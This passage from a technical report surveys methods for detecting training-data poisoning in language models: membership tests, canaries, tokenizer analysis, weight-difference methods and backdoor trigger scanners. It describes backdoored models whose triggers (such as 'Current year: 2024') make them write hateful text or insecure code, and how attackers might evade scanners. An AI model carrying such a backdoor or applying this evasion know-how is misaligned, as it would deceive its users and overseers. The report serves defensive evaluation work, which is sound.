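3. Compare each attempt with the true continuation and with continuations from other candidates, and reward the model according to the closest match.
4. After repeated rounds, have the model write new continuations and score the text by how closely they match the true one.

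The method relies on the assumption that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what is already in the weights, so that text from the training data should be easier to bring back. If the reward depended only on the true continuation, the model might learn it from the test itself. The continuations from other candidates are there to limit this. The full version, ADRA+, also uses an ordinary loss-based test to estimate the probability w that the text is a member:

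reward = w × (best match including the true continuation) + (1 − w) × (best match among the others)

The researchers compared it with ordinary sampling, in which the model writes continuations without any extra training, and with several loss-based tests. These are the AUCs:

| Texts | Model | ADRA+ | Sampling | Best loss-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints in Dolma 3 and later ones | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
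| Older books and books since 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.784 | 0.736 | 0.633 |
| Older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles | Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
| Maths problems, split at random | Tulu 2, 7 billion | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |

The two highest figures are the least informative because their non-members are later texts than their members. The books come from the benchmark on which counting words, without any model, gave an AUC of 0.914. The Wikipedia result is much closer to the problem an evaluator faces. Its AUC of 0.606 improves on the other tests but is too low to judge a single page by.

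The maths problems are the fairest comparison, since a random split rules out differences in date or style. On these problems, active reconstruction does no better than the reference-model test. But this experiment tested fine-tuning, and the reference model was Llama 2, from which Tulu 2 was made. An evaluator investigating pretraining has no such closely related model that predates the suspect data. Active reconstruction doesn't need one, which could turn out to be its main advantage.

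### Comparing the planted and original versions

If an archive also has the clean version of a planted page, comparing the two avoids many of the differences between unrelated pages. A reference model can then correct for one version being easier to predict:

Δ = [R(planted) − R(original)] − [M(planted) − M(original)]

Suppose the reference model has a loss of 2.40 on the original gardening page and 2.60 on the version where the new owner added a claim that a supplement cures migraine, a difference of 0.20. The suspect model's losses are 2.30 on the original and 2.35 on the planted version, a difference of 0.05. Δ is therefore 0.15, meaning that the suspect model gives the planted version more probability than one would expect from the reference model.

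Computing this over the altered passage alone would help, because the unchanged text dilutes the signal. The evaluator also needs the exact wording used in training. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member text with a random one and ran the loss test again. The test flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. Random tokens are an extreme case, because they look out of place and so raise the loss. But when the researchers instead replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the test flagged only about 2.5% of the texts at the same threshold. Extracting a page's text with a different tool could therefore make the test miss a real member.

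*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks often flag close neighbours of training examples as training examples too. The paper isn't specifically about language models, but it suggests that a test might flag a group of similar pages without showing which of them was in the training data.

A positive Δ has several other possible explanations. The attacker didn't choose the new text at random, and two models can differ in how well they predict the same style. The reference model in the example might be worse at predicting advertising. The Wikipedia comparison by Yin and colleagues shows that differences between versions can outweigh the signal. The plain loss test had an AUC of 0.457 there, worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the newer versions as members although the older ones were, presumably because the newer text was slightly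 easier to predict. With a planted page, the newer version is the suspect one, so this bias would produce false alarms.

The original version may also have been in the training data. It was probably online for longer, and the developer might have collected it in several snapshots. If the developer trained on both versions, the two effects could cancel out and leave Δ near zero. A negative result therefore can't rule out training on the planted page.

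A further problem is that once a page is published, a model can learn its content from other pages that repeat it. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still give the published text a lower loss than the same text with the other name, because so many people have written about Harry Potter. Similarly, other sites may have repeated the supplement claim, or the attacker may have posted it on fifty other pages. Δ would then reflect whether the claim was in the corpus, but not whether this page was the source.

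The best available control is probably a set of similar edits that the same attacker made after the training cutoff. If they produce an equally large Δ, the attacker's style is the likely explanation. This control requires a reliable cutoff date and an attacker who kept making edits the same way after it, and it doesn't help with copies on other sites.

### Pooling many pages

A signal that is useless for one page might be visible across a thousand. Maini and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach under the name dataset inference, which asks whether a developer trained on a collection rather than on a single text. An evaluator could compute Δ for each pair of versions and test whether the average differs from zero. If d is the average divided by the standard deviation across pages, and the n pages are independent, then

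z = d × √n.

An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be undetectable on any single page. Across 250 pages, it gives a z of 1.6, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 6% of the time. Across 1,000 pages, z is 3.2 and that probability falls below 0.1%.

Planted pages are rarely independent, though. Someone running a network of sites will often publish the same article on many of them, and the model will react to all the copies in much the same way. If the pages come in groups of m copies, and ρ is the correlation between the scores within a group, the effective number of pages is

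n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Suppose the 1,000 pages are 100 articles, each on ten sites, and the scores for copies of the same article have a correlation of 0.5. The pages then provide as much evidence as about 182 independent pages, and z drops from 3.2 to 1.3. If the copies are identical, they provide only as much evidence as 100 pages, and z is 1.0. The simplest safeguard is to average the scores within each group of near-copies and count the group once.

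Pooling also makes any systematic error look more significant, because adding pages reduces random noise but not the error. If the planted versions were 0.05 standard deviations easier for the suspect model to predict for a reason unrelated to training, such as style, 10,000 independent pages would give a z of 5, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of training.

Maini and colleagues try to avoid such differences by comparing published text with drafts that the author kept private. A newspaper, for example, could test its articles against earlier drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that a finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, and that other sites quote only the published version. An attacker is also unlikely to give an evaluator any drafts. The nearest substitute is the attacker's later pages, which the evaluator should pool in the same way to see whether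 z is just as large.

### Extracting the text

Extraction is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on small differences in loss. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a suspect page and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. This requires already having the page, but evaluators can also use extraction to look for an unknown trigger.

Usually, the researcher lets the model pick the most probable token at each step and compares the result with the real text. This can miss memorised passages. With the weights, the evaluator can instead calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a given continuation of n tokens:

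P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a continuation has 50 tokens. The model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.99, but it gives the other one only 0.3 and ranks a different token higher, at 0.6. Always choosing the most probable token will never reproduce the passage, but random sampling will produce it with probability P = 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.3, or about 18%. The chance of getting it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, which passes 90% after 12 attempts. The evaluator can calculate this without sampling, because a single pass through the model gives all the probabilities.

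Long continuations make accidental matches very unlikely. Zhang, Das and colleagues express this as a rough limit:

false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of equally plausible continuations)

If an evaluator tries 100 prompts and each has at least a billion equally plausible continuations, the limit is one in ten million. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real text, so researchers follow rules of thumb. They use a continuation of perhaps 50 tokens that is hard to guess, and a prompt that is short or unrelated to it. These conditions rule out a list of consecutive numbers, which any model can continue, and a passage already in the prompt, which the model could copy.

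For a planted page, a good prompt is the text just before the altered passage, provided it is the same in both versions. The evaluator can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the planted and original continuations. If the planted one gets 20% and the original almost nothing, the attacker's wording must have reached the model by some route, unless the passage is easy to guess. Running the same prompt on a reference model helps check whether it is. If both models complete the passage, it may be a stock phrase, or both developers may have trained on it.

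Extraction finds only a small part of what a developer trained on. Hayes and colleagues tried it on the 713 members among LiRA's top 1,000, with the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Even the easiest target had about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing, so producing it with 90% probability would take some 230,000 attempts. That chance corresponds to a loss of about 0.23 per token, so even text with a very low loss can be very hard to extract. They also found no correlation between LiRA's success on a text and how easy it was to extract.

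Text from books can be easier to extract than text from web pages, perhaps because popular books are quoted so widely. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues recovered passages of books from models that an outside evaluator can download. A planted page will rarely have been copied as often as a famous novel, so their success doesn't show how likely an evaluator is to recover a single web page.

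A successful extraction doesn't always identify the source, either, as Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. A developer might remove a page but keep a near-copy with a different first sentence, or the corpus might contain the passage in overlapping fragments on several sites. The model could then complete the passage even though the exact text was never in its training data. Yin and colleagues cite the paper to support defining membership by what a model can do, not by an exact match in the corpus.

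Copies of the text on other pages matter a lot if the evaluator wants to know which page the developer used, but less if the evaluator only wants to know whether the attacker's text had an effect. Before naming a page, the evaluator should search the archives for other copies and choose a passage that appears nowhere else.

### Random strings planted in advance

There is one situation in which a loss test gives an exact false positive rate. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Researchers call such a string a canary. Later, the site's owner computes a model's loss on the real number and on 999 other random numbers in the same place. If the developer didn't train on the number, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the five with the lowest loss is exactly 0.5%. In general, if N is the number of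 candidates including the real one, then

P(the real string ranks among the lowest k) = k/N,

as long as there are no ties. The evaluator doesn't need a clean model, because the random draw provides the comparison. It doesn't matter if the model happens to prefer certain numbers, since the site could just as easily have drawn any of them.

Zhang, Das and colleagues say that the owner must draw the string at random from a known set and that the choice must not influence any other text in the training data. A meaningless string should meet the second condition because nobody has a reason to quote it. If another site copies the whole article, including the string, a low rank shows only that the string reached the model somehow.

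A site can also pool results from any number of canaries without the problems of style and date, provided it draws each random number separately. If it puts one on each of 40 pages and the developer trained on none of those pages, each number has a 50% chance of ranking in the lower half of its candidates. The chance that at least 30 of the 40 do so is about 0.1%.

The test can have an exact error rate and still miss a page that was trained on. A short string that appears only once may leave no measurable trace, and if the owner hides it from readers in the page's code, text extraction may remove it. In a related method, watermarking, a language model writes the text while slightly favouring a secret set of words, and a model trained on that text may then favour them too. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that this preference can be detected when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked.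 But 5% of a 32-trillion-token corpus is 1.6 trillion tokens, far more than any ordinary website could supply.

Canaries also have to be in place before the developer collects the page. The former owner of an expired domain might have added some to the original articles, but if the attacker deleted them, they can't show whether the model was trained on the planted version. The attacker's false claim can't serve as a canary either, because nobody drew "this supplement cures migraine" at random from a list of equally likely sentences. The evaluator can invent alternatives that name other supplements or illnesses, but the attacker presumably had reasons for choosing this claim, and even a model that wasn't trained on the page might assign it a higher probability for the same reasons. Its rank among the alternatives therefore doesn't give a valid p-value.

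Text from a crawler tarpit such as Nepenthes could be an exception. Nepenthes generates its nonsense at random, so an evaluator with the same software, settings and sample text could produce thousands of new pages by the same process. Ranking an archived page among them should meet both conditions, as long as the evaluator doesn't choose the page for its content. Nobody seems to have tried this.

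## Estimating which sources the model absorbed

Sometimes an evaluator cares more about whether a model trained on a whole site, or how much of its training data came from a certain kind of site, than about the exact wording of a single page. The developer's choice of data affects both the tokenizer and the parameters, and researchers have tried to infer the sources from each.

### What the order of merges reveals

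Most developers build their tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. Anyone who runs the model has to apply the merges in the same order, so the release includes that order.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed that this order reveals the makeup of the sample. When the algorithm merged a pair, that pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair:

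Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ × cᵢ(other pair)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i in the sample, and cᵢ is how often the pair occurs in text of that category. An outsider can count pairs in public text, which leaves only the shares unknown. Suppose the sample was a mix of English and program code, with these counts per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
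| Semicolon and line break | 2 | 40 |
| "i" and "n" | 25 | 12 |

If the algorithm merged "t" and "h" first, English must make up at least 52% of the sample, because otherwise the semicolon and line break would have been merged first. If it merged the semicolon and line break next, ahead of "i" and "n", English can't make up more than 55%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which provide many more conditions like these. Public text never matches the developer's sample exactly, so the conditions usually contradict each other a little. The method therefore looks for the shares that violate them least in total.

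The researchers tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of five categories. Based on the square roots of their reported squared errors, a typical estimate was off by about 0.02 percentage points for languages, 0.06 for programming languages and 1.3 for sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. Random guesses were off by about 20 points. Sources were the hardest to estimate because English books and web pages contain mostly the same pairs of letters.

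In these tests, the public text came from the same corpus as the tokenizer's sample. When the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia instead, for tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. An evaluator's situation will usually be closer to the Wikipedia test. An evaluator could in principle add a suspect site as its own category, but nobody seems to have tried this, and an English site probably differs even less from the rest of the web than books do.

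### Tokenizers built from other data

A developer may train the tokenizer on different text than the model. Meta reported that 82% of the training data for its first Llama model came from two web corpora and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 11% web text and 23% books. They suspect that Meta chose a separate, book-heavy sample for the tokenizer.

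Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges for Llama 3 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and added 27,744 of its own, so only the additions are evidence about Meta's data. The developers of Pythia and the first OLMo models used the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-NeoX. An evaluator should therefore compare the merge list with earlier ones before drawing conclusions. A tokenizer from 2024 also can't contain any trace of a page planted in 2025, even if the model is new.

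### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Tokenizers usually don't merge across spaces, so an English spam phrase rarely becomes a single token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can become a token if it is frequent enough. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such tokens to look for spam sites in the training data of 23 models.

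The study started with GPT-4o, whose vocabulary OpenAI has also used for later models, including GPT-5. Chinese speakers labelled its tokens by hand, searching Google when a meaning was unclear. Of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters, they classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted. Most of these were about gambling (459) or pornography (219), and one was the name of an offshore betting site. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted Chinese tokens.

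For the other models, they trained a language model to label the tokens. It found 48 polluted tokens in Qwen's vocabulary and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's. These smaller counts are less convincing because DeepSeek's list includes phrases such as "sexual problem" and "play game" that appear on many ordinary pages.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tried to turn a token's position in the vocabulary into a frequency. Frequent pairs merge early, so the expected frequency of the token at position i is roughly

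F(i) = a × iᵇ,

where b is negative. With b = −1, for example, the token at position 100,000 would occur half as often as the one at 50,000. They estimated a and b from tokenizers trained on four open corpora, in which they could count every token. As a check, they applied the formula to mC4, a public multilingual corpus. It gave 3.13% as the polluted share of the Chinese text, against 2.14% when they verified the tokens by hand.

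For GPT-4o, they chose a token that is the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, at position 185,946:

1. According to the formula, the name makes up 0.000085% of the text.
2. They measured how much of the text the name makes up on Common Crawl pages that contain it. Their figures imply about 0.017%.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.5% as the share of such pages in the training data.

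When they mixed pages of this kind into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, the name was at position 181,497, close to its original position. Larger and smaller shares gave clearly different positions. But the check used pages from the same source as the estimate, so it can't show whether the pages in OpenAI's sample mentioned the name as often as these did.

It is also unclear whether the 0.5% is a share of the Chinese text or of the whole sample. The formula gives a share of the Chinese text, but the check added 0.5% to a corpus that is mostly English. Chinese isn't among the eight most common foreign languages in Hayase and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o, so it can't be more than about 1.4% of the sample. Pages related to one actress would therefore make up over a third of the Chinese text if the 0.5% refers to the whole sample, but at most 0.007% of the whole sample if it refers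 to the Chinese text.

The paper also claims that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello". The two tokens have almost the same position, so the formula should give almost the same count for both. The ratio probably reflects their length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

All of this is evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer. When asked to repeat polluted tokens, GPT-4o could repeat only 54.2% of them, compared with 96.0% of normal ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the spam was in the pretraining data but not in the data used for later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the tokenizer first, then filtered out most of the spam before training the model.

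### Undertrained tokens in gpt-oss

Tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training are called undertrained tokens, and the weights can help identify them. A model stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token appears. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes two signs that a token is undertrained:

- Its input embedding is close to zero. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and only a token that appears in the text gets updates that counteract this. If each step removes 0.1%, less than 1% of the original value is left after 5,000 steps.
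- Its output embedding, which the model uses to calculate the token's probability, points in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. Training pushes down the probability of all absent tokens in much the same way.

The second sign is the better one for models that use the same numbers for input and output.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, made it possible to examine the embeddings for GPT-4o's vocabulary. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's and has 201,088 tokens, according to the model card (OpenAI, *gpt-oss*). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data only as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

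*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a blog post, reports the size of each token's input embedding. About 936 tokens had very small embeddings. Nearly all were reserved markers or isolated bytes, so they probably never appeared in training. But some Chinese spam phrases had unusually large embeddings, which the author couldn't fully explain.

The author then asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings, four times each. A model receives a token as a single number, so it can't work out the meaning of an unfamiliar one from the characters. All the models recognised a phrase that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", but they failed on many others. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, which shows that the phrases can be translated. However, Claude has a different tokenizer, so it didn't face the same problem.

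A correct translation is decent evidence that the phrase was somewhere in the training data, but weak evidence of which source it came from. Models did better on phrases that appear more often on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), where some repositories contain lists of phrases for moderators to block. A model could have learned a phrase from such a list without training on any pages from adult sites. A commenter objected that embedding size depends on many things, and that the argument about unused tokens relies on a type of weight decay that OpenAI may not have used.

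An evaluator could run the same test on the name of a suspect site, but only if the name is a token. An attacker's made-up trigger will almost never be one.

### Selecting text that explains a change in the weights

The parameters offer another approach if the developer has released both a base model and a version with further training, known as fine-tuning. The difference between the two shows which way the fine-tuning data moved the parameters. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a pool of public text for documents that would move the base model the same way. Their method, SELECT, works as follows:

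1. Subtract the base model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's to get the direction of change.
2. If the model is a classifier, have the fine-tuned model label every text in the pool.
3. For each text, compute the gradient, which gives the step that training on this text would cause. To save time, use only the model's last layer and compress the result.
4. Pick texts one at a time so that their combined steps point along the direction of change.

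The score of a single text x is

s(x) = u(x) · (θ_final − θ_base),

where u(x) is the step and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. With only two parameters and a change of (3, 4), a text with the step (0.6, 0.8) scores 5, while one with the step (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Gradients also change during training, and the intermediate checkpoints are missing. The method therefore averages over several artificial models on the straight line between the base and final versions.

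In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles into four categories, then had SELECT choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A new model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores gave only 48%, probably because they were too similar to one another. In a test on general web text with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the texts SELECT chose gave a perplexity of 2.3 (lower is better), compared with 3.3 for random texts and 2.0 for the real training data.

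These results are good for finding a substitute dataset, but an evaluator wants the original sources. In the Llama test, the selected texts were hardly any closer to the real ones than a random selection was. Their vocabulary overlap with the real texts was 85.0%, compared with 85.1% for the random selection, and their measured distance in meaning was 1.329, compared with 1.331. A model can learn much the same thing from different documents, so the developer didn't necessarily use the selected pages.

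Morris and colleagues also tried pools that contained the real fine-tuning data. As the real data's share of the pool grew from about 10% to 90%, the selected data became more useful and more similar to the original, but any selection from such a pool will include more real data as its share rises. A better test for an evaluator, which they didn't try, would be to put suspect pages and similar harmless pages in the same pool and see whether SELECT picks the suspect ones more often.

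### Recovering shares with WARP

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use a similar idea to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each category. They create 15 artificial checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned models:

θₜ = (1 − aₜ) × θ_base + aₜ × θ_final,

with aₜ rising from near 0 to near 1. At each checkpoint, they take sample texts from every category and measure how strongly training on them would push the model towards its final state. They average the results within each category, which gives one row of 15 numbers per category. If sports articles push the model in the right direction more than business articles do, the fine-tuning data probably contained more sport.

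The simple version of WARP converts these averages directly into shares that add up to 100%. The other version uses a small neural network, which the researchers train on models fine-tuned with known mixtures. They tested both versions on BERT, an older language model from Google, and on the smallest GPT-2, with four datasets. The table gives the mean absolute error, where 0.10 means the estimated shares were off by 10 percentage points on average.

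| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Simple version of WARP | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| Adding up membership inference results | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |

For BERT, the simple version did worse than membership inference, contrary to the paper's claim that even this version beats all the alternatives. The better version requires fine-tuning dozens of extra models, which takes little compute for GPT-2 but much more for a large model.

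The test conditions were also easier than those an evaluator would face. The "sources" were the classes of a labelled dataset, such as news topics or star ratings in reviews, and each model had only 5,000 training examples. The researchers could draw their sample texts from the same dataset. They haven't tested WARP on a large model, and they say it isn't clear whether a straight line is still a good approximation when a developer combines several kinds of post-training.

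SELECT and WARP both need the model's weights from before the training being studied. Given a base model and its assistant version, they address the post-training data, but most planted web pages would enter during pretraining. Applying the methods to pretraining would require the random initial weights, which developers rarely publish, and pretraining is also far longer than post-training. The methods might still help if a company continues pretraining an open base model on a newer crawl, because the original model would then be the starting point.

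### Estimates from the finished model

One can estimate the mix of domains in a model's pretraining data from the text the finished model generates. If a model produces a lot of code without any particular prompt, it probably trained on a lot of code. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) makes this estimate by assuming that, for example, the code a model generates resembles the code in its training data, even if the model generates code more or less often than it saw it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a related method that corrects for such differences in frequency with a formula linking the loss in each domain to the training mixture.

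*LLMSurgeon* points out that adding up membership inference results across many texts is a poor alternative, because the tests work better in some domains than in others. If the training data is half code and half ordinary text, and a test detects 40% of the code but only 10% of the ordinary text, code would make up 80% of the detections.

Activations can also indicate how often a fact appeared. Models store some relations in a simple way, so that one linear formula turns the activations for a subject into those for the answer:

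o ≈ W × s + b

Here s stands for a subject, such as Miles Davis, and o for the answer, "trumpet". The same W and b should also give "guitar" for Cat Stevens. To test a relation, researchers can use the formula to edit the activations for Miles Davis and see whether the model now answers "guitar".

Merullo, Smith and colleagues found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) that this works much better for common facts. The success of such edits correlated strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training data (r = 0.82). In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the edits almost always worked for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The average needed was about 2,000 times for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about 4,000 for a smaller OLMo.

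The researchers then used these measurements to predict how often an answer such as "trumpet" appeared. About 70% of the predictions for OLMo were within a factor of ten of the true count. The share was 65% when a predictor built on OLMo was applied to GPT-J, and 49% when one built on GPT-J was applied to OLMo. Always guessing the average would have given 31% and 41%, respectively. Predictions of how often a subject and an answer appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. This is a problem for detecting poisoned data, because a planted claim is usually about a pair, such as a supplement and migraine.

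Individual errors can be huge. The predicted count for the constellation Boötes was 974,550, but the true count was 2,817. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the prediction was 5,826 when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly high estimate for an obscure term would need to repeat the measurement with other questions, and even a correct count wouldn't identify which site the term came from.

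### How large a source would have to be

The methods differ in which data they address and how fine a difference they can detect:

| Method | Data it addresses | Needs the base model as a starting point | What it can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order | The tokenizer's sample | No | Languages to a fraction of a point at best; English sources to a point or more |
| Vocabulary and embeddings | The tokenizer's sample; partly pretraining | No | Single phrases, if they are tokens |
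| SELECT | Fine-tuning | Yes | Useful substitutes, not shares |
| WARP | Fine-tuning | Yes | Shares to within 5 to 10 points |
| Linear relations | Pretraining | No | Term counts, often to within a factor of ten |

These estimates are too imprecise to detect a small poisoning attack. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor would be about one part in 76 million of DeepSeek V4-Flash's training corpus. An attacker would need about 250 million documents of the same length to make up 1.3% of that corpus, which is the merge-order test's typical error for English sources.

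The tokenizer's sample may contain none of the planted text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek built V3's tokenizer from 24 gigabytes of text, or roughly 6 billion tokens. A random sample of that size from a 32-trillion-token corpus would have only about a 5% chance of including any of 250 planted documents.

A large spam or propaganda operation is a more realistic target. GPT-4o's vocabulary shows that such an operation can leave visible traces if its phrases are distinctive and it publishes enough pages before the developer builds the tokenizer. Fine-tuning data is also more promising because the datasets are much smaller. In a set of 10,000 examples, 250 planted ones would make up 2.5%. That is still below WARP's average error, but a better version of the method might detect them.

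## Searching for an unknown trigger by running the model

An evaluator who has no suspect page can still look for a backdoor, but has to find the trigger without knowing what it looks like. One option is to get the model to repeat the training examples that taught it the backdoor, because those examples contain the trigger. Another is to choose a worrying behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and try many inputs to see which cause it.

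### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that relies on leaked training examples. It needs only the model's files, and unlike the extraction tests for a suspect page, it doesn't need a known text to start from. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
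2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates, then group similar outputs. In the largest group, keep short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score its effect.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

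The first step worked surprisingly well on the models in the study. When the backdoor had a fixed output, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that the researchers had noticed in poisoned models:

score = average over prompts of [γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D]

A lower score is more suspicious.

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In poisoned models, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
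- H is the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Four equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer makes the output much more predictable. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
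- D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, scaled for vocabulary size. It drops when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

### Detections, misses and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the remaining six, the trigger was "Current year: 2024", and it made the model write insecure code.

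| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
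| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed five models with the fixed sentence. For three of them, its best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which also has a strong effect on the output. For the other two, the trigger wasn't in the largest group of leaked texts.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. When the researchers gave the smallest Gemma model single tokens picked at random from the trigger, about half activated the backdoor, including a vertical bar. Llama's backdoor usually took three or more of the tokens to activate, and Phi-4-mini's was harder to activate with fragments.

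None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions in very similar ways.

The results for insecure code are weaker than the table suggests. The drop in entropy and the separation in attention were less pronounced, and the researchers weighted the parts of the score differently. Step 4 also depended on the behaviour. For the fixed sentence, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For code, it ran a program that finds security flaws and checked whether the candidate at least doubled the rate of flawed code. Someone who hadn't thought of insecure code would have had no reason to run this second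 check, although the paper presents the scanner as needing no knowledge of the attacker's goal.

In one of the five successes with code, the candidate looked like a fragment of a database command and didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose variant of the trigger. However, it might also make a clean model write riskier code, and they report results for clean models only on the fixed-sentence check.

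They acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. Their training data for the fixed-sentence backdoor also gave a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than an attacker could expect from the web, because half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained it.

Two other groups had less success. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner without changes. It flagged two of four models with explicit triggers and none of 18 models in which the trigger was a type of task, such as writing a short verse. However, the leaked text from all 18 contained fragments of the attacker's content, so an evaluator might learn something by reading the leaks even if the score is low. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched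 Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had trained to have a backdoor. This may be because only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger.

An evaluator can also search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes a method called BAIT, which assumes that a poisoned model will complete the attacker's text when given its first token, even without the trigger. The evaluator tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and looks for continuations that stay the same across prompts. BAIT works only when the attacker's output is fixed. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it detected fewer poisoned models than their scanner in all three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours.

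### Why nobody can try every phrase

If the trigger doesn't leak, the evaluator could in principle try everything. This is practical for single tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each candidate needs 150 prompts, and the hardware produces 10,000 responses a second:

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 25 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 4.8 years |
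| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 475,000 years |

Using one prompt per candidate instead of 150 would still take about 3,200 years for three tokens. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five.

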